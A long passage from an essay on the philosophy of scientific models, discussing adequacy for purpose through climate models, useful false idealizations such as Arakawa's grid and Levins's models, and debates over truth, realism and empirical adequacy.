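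Data can also favor one model over another when both can be made to fit equally well. In the climate example, suppose that direct measurements of aerosols give a 30 percent chance that A is 0.5 and a 5 percent chance that it is 1.5. A response of 0.5 fits the past warming only if A is 0.5, and a response of 1.0 fits it only if A is 1.5. The larger response therefore needs an unlikely amount of aerosol cooling, which makes the past warming six times as probable under the smaller response. The warming supports the smaller response by that factor, even though modelers also used it to tune A.

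Steele and Werndl find the same reasoning in published climate research, although the researchers may not have described it that way. In 2002 Harvey and Kaufmann used past temperatures to narrow the likely range for the cooling effect of aerosols from 0–3 to 0–1.5. They also found from the same temperatures that models with both natural and human influences do better than models with human influences alone.

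Steele and Werndl acknowledge that this defense has limits. It compares models only with one another, so it can show that a line is better than a curve even when neither is true. It also assumes that the past data are relevant to the future task. And it fails for evidence that people have already taken into account. A detective who suspects a rich guest because of an earring at the crime scene can't treat the earring as further evidence against her. Modelers who have spent years adjusting their models with the temperature record in view may be in the same position, because nobody can say how plausible they would have found each model without it. Separate data are then useful in practice, even if the logic of evidence doesn't require them.

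### A temperature record tested on invented data

Scientists who reconstruct past climates have a similar problem, since they can't measure past temperatures directly. They have found a way to test their methods on cases where they know the answer. In 2013, Marcott and colleagues published a reconstruction in *Science* covering the past 11,300 years, roughly the Holocene, the warm period since the last ice age. They combined 73 records from sources such as ocean sediments and ice cores. One of their purposes was to find out how the decade from 2000 to 2009 compared with the rest of the period. In their standard reconstruction, that decade was warmer than about 82 percent of the Holocene.

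But the dates of the samples are uncertain, and many samples lie more than a century apart. Averaging such records smooths out short warm and cold spells, so the reconstructed past varies less than the real one did. A recent decade can then seem more unusual than it is, because the averages hide the earlier warm decades it should be compared with.

To find out how much the method flattens temperature variation, the team tested it on artificial temperature series whose exact values they knew. They sampled these as sparsely as the real records and added similar errors. The method removed almost all variation lasting less than 300 years, but preserved about half at 1,000 years and nearly all beyond 2,000. When the team put a plausible amount of the lost variation back, the recent decade was warmer than about 72 percent of the Holocene instead of 82 percent.

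The test showed that the reconstruction was well suited to tracing slow changes over thousands of years, but needed correction before anyone could use it to rank a single decade. It didn't show that the reconstruction was good or bad in general. The corrected figure is still uncertain because it depends on how closely the artificial temperatures resemble the real ones.

### The models that warmed too much

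Climate scientists had to judge publicly whether their models were adequate when the latest generation arrived around 2019. Modeling groups around the world run their models on the same scenarios in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP, which was then in its sixth phase. Many CMIP6 models had an unusually high *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues found values from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, Zelinka's team traced much of the increase to the behavior of clouds over the Southern Ocean.

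In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) narrowed its estimate of climate sensitivity, judging it likely to be between 2.5 and 4 °C based on past warming, ancient climates and the physics of clouds and other processes. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022), 18 percent of the CMIP6 models had sensitivities above 5 °C. Studies had found that very sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also failed to simulate it well.

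The usual practice had been "model democracy", in which every model counts equally and the average serves as the best estimate. NASA's *Recognize the ‘Hot Model’ Problem* (2022) notes that the average had historically outperformed any individual model. This time the IPCC instead projected global temperature by combining a simpler model, set to the assessed sensitivity, with three methods that weighted models by their agreement with observed warming. Compared with the plain average, this lowered the projected temperature in 2100 by 0.2 to 0.7 °C, depending on the scenario, which reduced the further warming projected from 2015–2020 onward by 15 to 29 percent.

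The IPCC still used the hot models, however, in its maps of the world at 1.5, 2 or 4 °C of warming (RealClimate, 2021). For these maps, scientists take each model's results from the time when it reaches the given temperature. Suppose a hot model reaches 2 °C in 2040 and a cooler one in 2055. The hot model is probably wrong about the date, but it may be as good as any other on where it will rain less once the world is 2 °C warmer. The Carbon Brief article gives the example of drought in the southwest of North America, which is very uncertain but has little to do with a model's sensitivity. It also recommends hot models for studying unlikely disasters, since there is still more than a 5 percent chance that the true sensitivity is above 5 °C.

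| Purpose | Treatment of the hot models |
|---|---|
| Estimating the likely global temperature in 2100 | The IPCC gave them less weight |
| Mapping the climate at 2 °C of warming | The IPCC kept them |
| Studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes | Researchers can choose them deliberately |

An abstract for a 2022 conference, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, uses these decisions as an example of judging models by their adequacy for a purpose. That seems correct, but the method has weaknesses. The climate at 2 °C of warming can depend on how fast the world gets there, so a hot model's map may be somewhat inaccurate. Excluding models also discards information. Keeping only those within the IPCC's likely range for sensitivity excludes 60 percent of the models. The Carbon Brief article favors screening by the *transient climate response*, the warming when steadily rising carbon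 dioxide has doubled. This excludes 40 percent and reproduces the IPCC's temperature projections about as well.

Researchers also disagree on how much weight the hot models deserve. McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024) begin their abstract by answering the question in their title, *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill of Climate Model Ensembles?*, with "It depends." In *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026) weighted 37 CMIP6 models by how well they matched observed temperatures, without relying on expert judgment about which sensitivities are reasonable. Their average estimate of the warming per ton of carbon dioxide was higher than the IPCC's and less uncertain. But their analysis uses the years from 2016 to 2024, and natural swings in the climate can be large over nine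 years.

### Current practice for CMIP7

The seventh phase of the project, CMIP7, has not brought general agreement on how to use present-day observations to narrow projections, and much of the field still weights models equally. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateBench v2.0*, describe a new system that runs standard checks on each CMIP7 model as soon as its data are published. The checks compare the model's simulation of the past with observations but don't weight its projections.

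Watson-Parris and colleagues propose a set of tests for one stated purpose, projecting regional changes in temperature and rainfall by 2050 compared with 1995–2014. A model must first obey basic physics, for instance by conserving energy. Evaluators then score it against observations since 2015, which came too late for CMIP6 developers to tune their models to. They also test it on three past climates, including the last ice age.

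Models that learn from data can also be tested in a way similar to the test with artificial temperatures. Evaluators treat the output of an existing climate model as if it were the real world, give the learned model only the historical part, and test how well it predicts the rest. A learned model can score well on today's climate by relying on shortcuts that fail under new emissions. Evaluators can detect that failure here because they know how the simulated future turns out. But a learned model that predicts another model's future may have learned that model's errors along with its physics.

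Watson-Parris and colleagues treat agreement with the observations since 2015 as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model, and they don't claim that the tests establish adequacy for 2050.

### Rainfall in one part of London

The case for adequacy is weaker when the purpose is more detailed. In 2009 the UK government released UKCP09, a set of projections meant to help planners adapt to climate change. It gave probabilities for changes in temperature, rainfall and other quantities through the end of the century, for squares of land 25 kilometers across. A planner could look up how likely summer rainfall in a particular part of London was to decrease by a given percentage.

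UKCP09 mainly used a model from the Met Office's Hadley Centre, which its scientists knew was imperfect. They ran many versions of the model with different settings to see how much the settings mattered. To estimate the errors that no choice of settings could remove, they compared the model with models from other research centers and widened the range of outcomes accordingly.

Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013), in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, object that this last step works only if the models' errors are largely independent, whereas all current climate models share some errors. Suppose, for example, that summer rain in a region will fall by 10 percent. The main model projects a fall of 25 percent, and four others project 20, 23, 27 and 30. The main model is within 5 points of the others, so its users conclude that it is probably accurate to within about 5 points. It is actually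 off by 15, because all five models treat summer storms too crudely in the same way. Comparing the models can't reveal this error, and no statistical treatment of their output can remove it.

Frigg, Smith and Stainforth accept that people are warming the climate, and they note that rough knowledge of the future climate may be enough for deciding to cut emissions. An engineer choosing the diameter of a London storm drain needs much more detailed knowledge. They doubt that anyone can yet supply it for the end of this century.

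The UKCP09 guidance described its probabilities as the degree to which the available evidence supports each outcome, so the scientists didn't promise that rainfall would match them. This is a fair defense of the scientists, but it doesn't make the probabilities adequate for sizing a drain. If all the models share an error of 15 points, an engineer who relies on them will build a drain of the wrong size.

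### Real possibilities

The philosopher Joel Katzav thinks that if scientists can't test long-term projections directly, and can't tell how much the indirect tests prove, they should stop trying to establish that models are adequate for predicting the climate to within a stated margin. Instead, they should ask whether the outcomes that models produce are *real possibilities*. *Model Evaluation* summarizes a real possibility as roughly something that we have no good reason to think could not be the case. Scientists could then judge, where they can, how remote each possibility is.

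Nobody can tell from past warming whether Model A or Model B is right, so a claim to know future warming within half a degree would be unfounded. But with no other evidence, both 2.5 °C and 5 °C are real possibilities, and a city can prepare for both by building a flood wall with foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later. If geologists then show that Model B gets a past cold period badly wrong, the case for treating 5 °C as a real possibility weakens.

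Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is an easier purpose, so Katzav has changed the purpose but kept the same standard. If evaluators remain unsure whether a model is adequate for any purpose they care about, that is because they know too little, not because the standard is flawed.

Parker seems right about this, though a milder form of Katzav's worry still applies. One good model run may be enough to show that an outcome is possible, but planners usually want to know the full range of possible outcomes, including the worst case. Models that share an error can miss part of that range. In the London example, the five models projected falls in rainfall of 20 to 30 percent. Each of those may have been a real possibility, but a planner who took them as the limits would have ruled out the 10 percent fall that happened.

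## Can a false model serve better than a truer one?

The rainfall models in the London example failed because they shared an error. Other models contain large, well-known errors yet serve their purpose as well as more accurate models, or better. People who defend such models may mean that the errors do no harm, that they save time or money, or that they improve the result. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

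### Harmless errors and cheap ones

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, apply the adequacy standard to data and give a clear example of a harmless error. A scientist suspects that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, so she checks whether the impact and the extinction happened at the same time. She dates samples from both events with the same radioactive method. In its simplest form, the calculation is

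age = ln(1 + D/P) / λ

Here P is the number of radioactive atoms left in the sample, D is the number that have decayed, and λ is the rate of decay. Suppose both events happened 66 million years ago, but her figure for λ is 5 percent too low. She dates both to about 69.5 million years ago, which is about 3.5 million years too early, but she still correctly concludes that they happened at the same time.

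She does need the method to be precise, meaning that repeated measurements agree closely. If they scattered by three million years, she couldn't tell simultaneous events from events a million years apart. She also has to be right that both ages have the same bias. In another of Bokulich and Parker's examples, a meteorologist reads 35 millimeters on a rain gauge and knows that the figure is too low, because wind kept some of the rain out. The reading still shows that more than 10 millimeters fell. Both scientists can ignore an error because they know something true about it. (A model for planning a robot's route can likewise ignore the wallpaper, if the wallpaper really has no bearing on the route.)

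Scientists sometimes use a false model because a truer one would be impractical. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) imagined a model that copied the full complexity of living populations. It would need perhaps 100 equations and hundreds of measured quantities, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. The computers of the time couldn't solve the equations, and a solution would be too complicated to mean anything to a biologist. The team that modeled the Rhine delta had a milder version of this problem and gave up some accuracy for speed. But a faster computer or a later deadline would remove this reason for preferring the cruder model.

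### Leaving out a variable that matters

A small statistical example shows how a falsehood might improve the result. Suppose that some outcome y really depends on two variables:

y = bx₁ + 0.1x₂ + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 1. Both variables have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are uncorrelated. An analyst with n observations wants to predict y in new cases and must decide whether to include x₂.

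Leaving out x₂ amounts to assuming that its coefficient is 0, which is false. Every prediction then omits 0.1x₂, and the average square of that term is 0.01. If the analyst includes x₂, she has to estimate its coefficient from the data. The estimate varies around 0.1 with a variance of 1/n, which adds 1/n to the average squared error. The other sources of error are practically the same for both models.

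| Observations | Error added by leaving out x₂ | Error added by estimating its coefficient | Chance that the estimate has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 31 percent |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 16 percent |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 2 percent |

The false model predicts better with fewer than 100 observations and worse with more. The difference is small for one variable, because the noise alone contributes an error of 1, but it grows with the number of variables. With 20 variables like x₂ and 50 observations, leaving them all out adds 0.2 to the error, while estimating all their effects adds 0.4.

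The false model does better here only because the analyst has too few data to estimate the coefficient of x₂ accurately. The true coefficient is 0.1, so the false model, which ignores x₂ and thereby sets the coefficient to 0, is off by 0.1. With 25 observations, the analyst's estimate is typically off by about 0.2. So although the true model has the right form, once fitted it is usually further from the truth about x₂. If someone told her that the coefficient was 0.1, the true model would do better at every sample size.

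### Arakawa's grid

In 1955 the meteorologist Norman Phillips simulated the circulation of the whole atmosphere with six equations and reproduced its main wind patterns. After about four weeks of simulated time, the energy in the model surged and the patterns broke down into disorder.

Küppers and Lenhard (2005) report in *Validation of Simulation* that most researchers responded by trying to smooth the errors away, hoping to get closer to a true solution of the equations. Akio Arakawa of the University of California, Los Angeles, instead rewrote the calculation so that the simulated flow conserved its kinetic energy. Real air doesn't do this, since friction turns part of the energy into heat, and many colleagues were skeptical. According to *Arakawa's Computation Device*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, some of them also objected that real air doesn't conserve enstrophy,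 a measure of how much the air is spinning. Arakawa replied that holding it constant was only a device to make the calculation behave more realistically.

Arakawa's device worked. In 1978 Jule Charney ran three atmospheric models from the same starting conditions. Only Arakawa's varied in the irregular way that the real atmosphere does outside the tropics, because the other two needed heavy smoothing to stay stable. Küppers and Lenhard conclude that in simulation "performance beats theoretical accuracy". They compare Arakawa's device with one of von Neumann's, which the philosopher Eric Winsberg has also discussed. Von Neumann gave the fluid a viscosity that it doesn't have in order to simulate shock waves realistically.

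Arakawa's own paper makes the assumption look less false. *Computational Design for Long-Term Numerical Integration of the Equations of Fluid Motion* (Arakawa, 1966) starts from an equation for a simplified fluid that moves in two dimensions without friction. In that fluid, motion carries energy and spin from place to place but creates neither. The usual way of putting the equation on a grid breaks this rule, because the grid can't represent eddies smaller than its boxes and misrepresents them in a way that adds false energy to the flow. Even a small error of this kind ruins a long simulation. If each step adds 1 percent, the energy is about 21,000 times too large after 1,000 steps.

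Arakawa found that an equal mixture of three existing grid formulas conserves both quantities. His scheme was false of real air, which has friction, but a modeler can add friction as a separate term. The scheme was truer to the equation than the usual formula, whose failure to conserve the two quantities had caused the explosion. For a simple wave moving diagonally across the grid, however, its leading error at each moment is twice that of the usual formula. Arakawa accepted such errors, which stay small over thousands of steps, to remove one that grows.

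Küppers and Lenhard are right that nobody could have judged the model by the accuracy of its equations alone. But this case also depends on box size, because the difference between Arakawa's formula and the usual one disappears as the boxes shrink.

### Independent lies and useful failures

Levins thought no manageable model could be as general, realistic and precise as population biologists would like, so they would always have to give something up. Fishery biologists gave up generality and made testable short-term forecasts for one population at a time. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote general predator-prey equations that ignored time lags, and hoped many of the errors would cancel. Levins preferred to give up precision. He assumed only that one quantity rises or falls with another, and predicted, for example, that a species will use a wider range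 of conditions in one kind of environment than in another.

A biologist who uses a simplified model can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from a false simplification. Levins therefore built several models with different simplifications and trusted the results they shared, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Three of his models led to the conclusion that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a broader range of conditions. By contrast, a standard model of population growth implied that species with a high natural rate of increase have smaller populations on average, but adding a term for extra predation could reverse this result, so Levins refused to treat it as a biological fact.

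The method depends on the models' errors being independent, and the London rainfall models' errors were not. Two of Levins's three models ignored genetics, so he included genes in the third to help keep their errors independent.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that generality, realism and precision can't always vary separately, so the trade-off isn't a necessary one. Levins complained in a 1993 reply that they had turned his remarks about how to build models into a classification of finished models. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) also defends Levins against Orzack and Sober. The claim about practice is more modest and easier to believe. Biologists with limited data and time have to choose among the three virtues, whether or not some ideal model could have them all.

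In *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, the philosopher William Wimsatt describes a different use for false models, which is to help scientists find out what they have left out. His main example is the mapping of fruit-fly genes by Thomas Hunt Morgan's group. Chromosomes sometimes swap segments, and a swap is more likely to separate two genes on the same chromosome if they are far apart. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant used this to work out the order of genes. On the simplest model, the rates of separation add up. If genes A and B separate in 20 percent of cases, and B and C also in 20 percent, then A and C should separate in 40 percent.

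For distant genes, the observed rate was lower than the sum because two swaps between A and C put them back together. If the two intervals between A and C each have a swap rate of 20 percent and the swaps are independent, both happen in 4 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2). The simple model counts these cases twice when it should not count them at all, so the true rate would be 32 percent, not 40. The gap between the model's false prediction and the observed rate therefore shows how common double swaps are. The assumption of independence was also false, but it helped Sturtevant discover that double swaps were rarer than it implied, and he proposed that one swap hinders another nearby.

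Wimsatt's condition is that scientists can trace a failure to a particular part of the model. Morgan's group could do this, but Oreskes and colleagues doubted that groundwater modelers usually can. Wimsatt grants that a true model would always be preferable, but says "this is never a choice that we are given". The false models in his example are useful because they lead to truer ones.

### Understanding through falsehoods

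Some philosophers think falsehoods have a value of their own. Catherine Elgin argues that "felicitous falsehoods" are central to scientific understanding. She rejects *veritism*, here the view that explanations have to be true. Angela Potochnik defends a similar position in *Abandoning Veritism*. Understanding is a state of mind, so an explanation has to suit both the facts and the people who want it. A false simplification can reveal a pattern that the full details would hide.

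Potochnik's best example is the use of game theory to explain cooperation. The models assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success, which ignores how organisms inherit traits. This assumption lets the models capture a pattern of cooperation that bacteria and governments share. A biologist who replaced the assumption with the real genetics of one species would describe that species more accurately but miss the pattern. Scientists also keep using such models when they have more accurate ones, which suggests that the false assumptions are not just a stopgap.

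Michael Strevens disagrees about what the falsehoods do. On his view, as Potochnik summarizes it, an idealization marks a factor that makes no difference to what someone is explaining. In the example of the mole of carbon dioxide in 20 liters, a physicist who says that the molecules exert no forces on one another is conveying that the forces hardly matter to the pressure, which is true. The explanation then contains only truths. Potochnik replies that the false assumption is part of the explanation. A model of how cooperation spreads has to include some account of inheritance, and this one includes a false account.

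She concedes that philosophers can keep veritism if they want to, and insists that explanations still have to meet some standard of accuracy. The two views are therefore closer than their labels suggest. If someone squeezes the gas into 0.2 liters, the forces between molecules matter, and the ideal gas law no longer explains the pressure on either view. Potochnik and Strevens both require that the ignored factor make little difference. They disagree about whether to count the false assumption as part of the explanation, but the answer doesn't affect whether the model is adequate.

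### Friedman's assumptions

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman went much further, arguing that unrealistic assumptions don't count against an economic theory, and even that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". Hoyningen-Huene, in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, connects this remark with the sociologist Max Weber's ideal types, which are deliberately one-sided pictures of social life. On that reading the remark is less outrageous, because a theory that explains a lot with a little has to leave most things out.

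Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. Suppose an economist predicts the effect of a sales tax and assumes there is no foreign trade. She may mean that trade has a negligible effect on the result. That may well be true, even though the assumption, taken literally, is false of almost every country. If trade does matter, because many shoppers live near a border, her prediction will be wrong.

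She may instead mean that her theory applies only to countries without foreign trade, which Musgrave calls a domain assumption. A lack of realism is then a serious defect, the reverse of what Friedman claimed, because a theory about countries that don't exist has nothing to predict. Or the assumption may be heuristic, a temporary simplification until she adds trade. In that case it is too early to test the prediction.

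Musgrave's distinction greatly weakens Friedman's claim. When a theory predicts well despite a negligibility assumption, it does so because the factor really is negligible. Its success therefore depends on a truth about the economy that the assumption, taken literally, contradicts.

### When the purpose changes

Users who know why a falsehood did no harm can often tell which new purposes it will survive.

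The scientist with the biased decay rate can put events in order as long as she dates them all by the same method. But if she compares her date for the impact with a colleague's correct date for the extinction, she will conclude that the asteroid struck 3.5 million years too early to have killed the dinosaurs.

With 25 observations, the false model, which leaves out x₂, predicts better on average than the truer model, which includes it. This holds even for people with much higher or lower values of x₂, because the errors of both models grow in the same proportion. But if x₂ is the dose of a drug and y is a patient's health, the truer model is more useful to a doctor deciding whether to raise or lower the dose. It gives the right direction 69 percent of the time, while the model without x₂ can't help with that decision.

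Arakawa noted that conserving either energy or enstrophy is enough to prevent the explosion, though he thought it better to conserve both. Any of the three options is adequate for someone who only needs a stable simulation, but the choice matters for someone studying the flow's long-term average behavior. *Statistical mechanics of Arakawa's discretizations* (2007) compares the three in a simplified model of flow over uneven ground and finds that the long-run statistics depend heavily on which quantities the scheme conserves.

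The assumption that offspring inherit their parents' traits unchanged helps to explain cooperation, but it would mislead anyone explaining why sickle-cell anemia persists. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do best. If their children always inherited one copy too, everyone would end up with one copy. But when two such people have children, each child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two copies and the disease.

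Levins describes a change of purpose across population genetics. Its founders, J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, assumed a constant environment and knew that this was false. They wanted to find out whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. In the simplest model, a gene with a constant advantage of 1 percent per generation goes from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 900 generations, and a gene with a constant advantage of 0.1 percent takes about 9,000. If the advantage varies between those two values, the time falls in between, so weak selection could account for evolution whether or not the environment is constant. Levins wanted to know why some species are specialists and others are generalists. That depends on how the environment varies, so a model with a constant environment can't be used to explain it.

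## Does judging by purpose do away with truth?

The scientist who dated the asteroid impact 3.5 million years too early still correctly concluded that the impact and the extinction happened at the same time. Her dating method was adequate because that conclusion was true. So people who judge models by their purpose still need something to be true, whether it is the model's assumptions, the conclusions they draw from the model, or the claim that the model is adequate.

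### A false model and a true answer

Model B, one of the two simple climate models compared earlier, shows how a model can give a correct result from incorrect values. In its formula, s × (G − A), the response s is 1.0 and the aerosol cooling A is 1.5. Suppose both should be 0.5, as in Model A. With greenhouse heating G at 2.5, the errors cancel and Model B still gives the correct past warming of 1 °C.

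A scientist uses Model B to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of this warming. She sets the aerosols to zero, gets 1.0 × 2.5 = 2.5 °C, and concludes that the gases did. With the correct response she would have got 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 °C, which is also more than the planet actually warmed, so her conclusion is true. So it is also true that Model B was adequate for answering her question, although two of its assumptions are badly wrong.

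If she then asks, to within half a degree, how much the planet would have warmed without aerosols, Model B gives her twice the right figure. Her conclusion is now false, and so is the claim that the model is adequate for this purpose.

Parker's account gives up only the requirement that a model's assumptions be true. Predicting an event or finding its cause still requires a true conclusion. But if a consulting firm's goal is to win clients, an impressive-looking model could be adequate for that purpose even if all its forecasts were wrong. It would still have to be true that the model wins clients.

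The scientist was not just lucky with her first question. Any version of the model that matches the past warming of 1 °C satisfies

s × G = 1 + s × A

If aerosols cool the planet, then A is positive and greenhouse gases alone would have caused more than 1 °C of warming, whatever the value of s. Her conclusion therefore depends on three true assumptions: greenhouse gases warm the planet, aerosols cool it, and the sun and other influences had little effect. In *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017) give the general rule that a theory is acceptable for a job only if it is accurate enough about whatever that job depends on. They admit that the rule is trivial. Working out which facts a job depends on is much harder, and in this case it required some algebra.

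### Farms around an imaginary town

People can learn something true from a model even when its most obvious output is false. In 1826 the German economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen imagined a town in the middle of a flat, uniformly fertile plain with no navigable river. Farmers grow whatever pays best after the cost of carting it to town. Suppose a hectare of vegetables earns 100 thalers next to the town and 10 less for each kilometer of distance, because vegetables spoil, while a hectare of grain earns 40 and loses only 2 per kilometer. The farms then form rings around the town, because vegetables pay better up to 7.5 kilometers away and grain pays better from there to 20 kilometers, where it stops earning anything.

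Real farms don't form neat rings. If a river halves the cost of transport in one direction, the boundary between vegetables and grain moves out to 15 kilometers on that side. But transport costs still push perishable and bulky goods toward the town, which is what economists learn from the model. In *Models and the locus of their truth*, Mäki argues that the model's false assumptions help it convey this truth by removing everything else that affects what farmers grow. He rejects the popular view that modelers can approach the truth only by adding the rivers and hills back.

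Mäki argues that the model itself can be true. The philosopher Ronald Giere disagreed because he considered models abstract objects and reserved truth for claims about how they resemble their targets. Both views require the claim about transport costs to be true, so a user of the model has little reason to choose between them.

In *Mirrors Without Warnings*, Frigg and Nguyen set out the wider puzzle as three claims that can't all be right: science must be true to be acceptable, its claims must be taken literally, and much acceptable science is literally false. Catherine Elgin, whose felicitous falsehoods were discussed earlier, gives up the first claim. Frigg and Nguyen point out that one can give up the second instead. This suits von Thünen's model, because its rings shouldn't be read as a map of Germany.

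### Does the claim of adequacy have to be true?

Lusk and Elliott extended adequacy for purpose from models to hypotheses. But the claim that a model is adequate is also a hypothesis. If that claim only has to be adequate for some purpose, the same seems to apply to the claim that it is adequate, and so on without end.

Suppose an official says that a storm-surge model is adequate for deciding when to evacuate a town. A resident asks whether this is true. The official replies that the claim only has to serve a purpose, which is to make people obey evacuation orders. The resident asks whether it is true that the claim makes people obey, and the official names another purpose. However long this goes on, the official gives the resident no reason to expect a flood when the model predicts one.

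The official can end the series at the first step. On Parker's definition, the model is adequate for repeated use if the forecasters would very likely get the right answer with it. That depends on the sea, the model and the forecasters, not on whether anyone benefits from believing that the model is adequate. The official may still lack the evidence to tell whether it is.

A defender of the series might reply that a claim of adequacy can be slightly false and still good enough. If the official says the model is right on 95 nights out of 100 and the true figure is 94, the error is unlikely to harm anyone. But the claim is good enough here because it is true that the model is right on more than 90 nights out of 100, which is a less precise claim.

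More radically, the philosopher Paul Teller (2009) would judge knowledge by standards that depend on context and interests, like those we apply to maps, instead of requiring it to be true without qualification. Even "more than 90 nights out of 100" is not perfectly precise, since on some nights the water may reach the danger level in one street and not in the next. If there is one such night in a hundred, the success rate is between 93 and 95 percent, depending on how the official counts it. That whole range is above 90, so the official's claim holds on any reasonable reading. A claim can be slightly vague without needing a further purpose to support it.

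### James and Russell

The American philosopher William James offered a way to avoid the question by tying truth itself to what works. In *Pragmatism* (1907), he called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He added that a belief has to be expedient in the long run and on the whole, so a single lucky forecast would not make it true.

Bertrand Russell thought that treating truth as a matter of good effects made simple questions absurdly complicated. Anyone who wants to know whether Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 can look it up. On this view, Russell wrote in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), they would first have to compare the effects of believing that he did with those of believing that he sailed in 1491 or 1493. Russell also remarked that believing in Santa Claus works very well, though Santa Claus doesn't exist.

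James's definition also leads to the same infinite regress. To call a belief true, someone would have to know that it has good effects, but the claim that it has good effects would itself be true only if believing that claim had good effects, and so on.

Parker's view avoids Russell's objection because it doesn't define truth. Parker can say that Model B is both false and adequate for the scientist's first question. Someone who equates truth with usefulness will find it hard to explain how a model can be both.

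### What explains success?

*Scientific realists* think a model's success is evidence about whether it is true, even if a model can do its job with false assumptions. Musgrave's *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism* describes realism as the view that science seeks the truth and sometimes finds it. The best-known argument for realism comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that it is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. The argument is that theories far from the truth would be unlikely to predict so much so accurately.

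Few realists infer from this that a successful theory is true in every part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, one group believes only the parts needed to explain the success, such as those from which scientists derived new predictions. For Model B, this means believing that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but not that s is 1.0. Adequacy for purpose fits easily with this kind of realism, because asking why a model works is a way of finding out which parts of it to believe.

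One objection to Putnam's argument is that a theory's success is like a positive result on a medical test. Suppose a test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people. If 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, 10 sick people and 99 healthy ones test positive, so only about 9 percent of those who test positive are sick. Likewise, if very few of the theories that scientists might propose are close to the truth, most successful theories could be far from it. The objection makes success weaker evidence of truth than it seems, but it doesn't refute realism, because nobody knows how many theories are close to the truth.

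Bas van Fraassen, the best-known opponent of realism, replies to Putnam that successful theories are no more surprising than well-adapted animals, because scientists discard the theories that fail. This explains why the theories we still have are successful, but it doesn't explain why any particular theory succeeds or give us a reason to expect further success. If 1,024 people flip coins to predict whether each of ten storms will flood a town, on average one of them will be right every time, but that person's eleventh prediction will be no more reliable than anyone else's. Van Fraassen does say that surviving theories have captured real regularities. If so, they should keep working, but selection alone can't show that they have.

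### Right about everything observable

Van Fraassen asks less of a theory than realists do, but far more than success at one task. He holds that science aims at *empirical adequacy*, which a theory has if what it implies about observable things and events is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, this covers everything people could observe, including what nobody ever will. It doesn't cover things people can detect only with instruments, such as bacteria. Someone who accepts a theory may use it and talk as if it were true while remaining undecided about whether its claims about bacteria are true.

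Van Fraassen admits that believing a theory is empirically adequate already goes well beyond the evidence. But he sees no reason to go further and believe that the theory is true, and he denies that taking one risk of error justifies taking a greater one.

Richard Healey objects that scientists accept many theories that they know are wrong about some observable facts. A possible reply is that acceptance comes in degrees, so a scientist can mostly accept a theory that is mostly right about what people can observe. This reply seems fair, but it moves van Fraassen's view closer to adequacy for purpose, because someone has to decide which failures matter.

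Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright go further and deny that empirical adequacy should be a minimum requirement. They argue that many jobs don't need it, and that insisting on it is like buying a Swiss Army knife to cut bread when a bread knife costs less and cuts better. They think the requirement would make sense only for people who wanted to use any theory for any prediction without considering which one to trust. Yet they are realists about whatever a job requires. If doctors need to be right about microbes to cure a stomach ache, they should try to be right about them, whether or not microbes can be observed.

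Van Fraassen has also argued that once a scientist accepts a graph as her representation of the deer population in Princeton, she can't separate whether a theory fits the graph from whether it fits the deer. Bokulich and Parker reject this. Scientists often correct data that they suspect don't match the world. Suppose the graph puts the population at 200 because the observers missed 60 deer in the woods. A model that also gives 200 fits the graph but may be inadequate for deciding how many deer hunters can shoot. So even when the purpose is practical, the model's success depends on the real deer population.

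### Perspectives and imperfect models

Other philosophers accept that science can be right about the world but deny that it aims at one complete and perfectly accurate description. Giere compared scientific theories to color vision. People with ordinary vision see red and green as different, and some colorblind people don't, but both groups see the world from a perspective. For Giere, scientists likewise describe the world accurately from the perspective of a theory or an instrument. Michela Massimi adds that scientists working from other perspectives must be able to assess such claims, so their success isn't judged only from the perspective that produced them. *Understanding Perspectivism*, edited by Massimi and McCoy, applies the idea to subjects including molecular biology and measurement.

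Teller argues in *Rise, and (Impending) Fall of Physics Fundamentalism* that scientists make models that are "right enough" for a limited range of uses, and that these models often can't be joined together. Physicists treat water as continuous in fluid mechanics, for example, but as a collection of particles in statistical mechanics, and taken literally, the two descriptions contradict each other. Teller objects to the view that science mirrors nature by adding one exactly true piece at a time.

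Models with contradictory assumptions need not lead to contradictory conclusions. An engineer who treats water as continuous may calculate that three liters a second will flow through a pipe. If that is correct, it is also correct for a physicist who studies molecules. The engineer's perspective determines which question she asks and how exact the answer has to be, but not whether the answer is right.

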